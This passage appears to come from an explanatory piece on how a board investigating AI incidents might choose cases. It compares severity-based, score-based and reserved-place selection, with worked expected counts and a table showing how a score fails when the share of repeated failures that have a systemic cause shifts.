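| New kind of failure | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everything else | 750 | 26 | 3.5% |

The example assumes that staff sort the notifications correctly and pick at random within a group. It also assumes that every investigation costs the same and finds a systemic cause if there is one.

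If the board selects its ten cases by severity alone, all ten will involve grave harm, and it can expect to find two systemic failures. If it selected ten at random from all the cases, it could expect to find one.

The board could instead score failures, giving points for each feature according to how often it has indicated a systemic cause in the past. Occurring at several deployers is the feature that has done so most often, so failures with that feature fill all ten places, and the board finds six systemic failures.

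With reserved places, the board takes two cases from each of the first five groups. It can expect to find

2 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 3.4.

The score performs best by a wide margin as long as its points are right. Suppose a viral news story leads customers of many companies to report the same harmless quirk, and the share of repeated failures with a systemic cause drops from 60% to 10%. Staff haven't noticed the drop yet, so they haven't changed the points.

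| How the board chooses | Systemic failures found at 60% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Score | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Two reserved places for each group | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Five places by score, one reserved for each group | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The score drops from the best method to the worst, while reserved places lose much less. If *r* is the share of repeated failures with a systemic cause, the score finds 10*r* systemic failures and reserved places find 2 × (1.1 + *r*). The two are equal when *r* is 27.5%, so the score can find more even when well over half of repeated failures have no systemic cause.

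An established board with thousands of old files could probably estimate *r* well enough to trust a score. A new AI board would have to guess *r*, and if it chose cases by score alone, it would investigate and learn about only repeated failures. Two reserved places a year would give it ten finished cases from each group after five years. That is enough to tell roughly which features are good clues, unless AI systems have changed so much that the early cases no longer apply.
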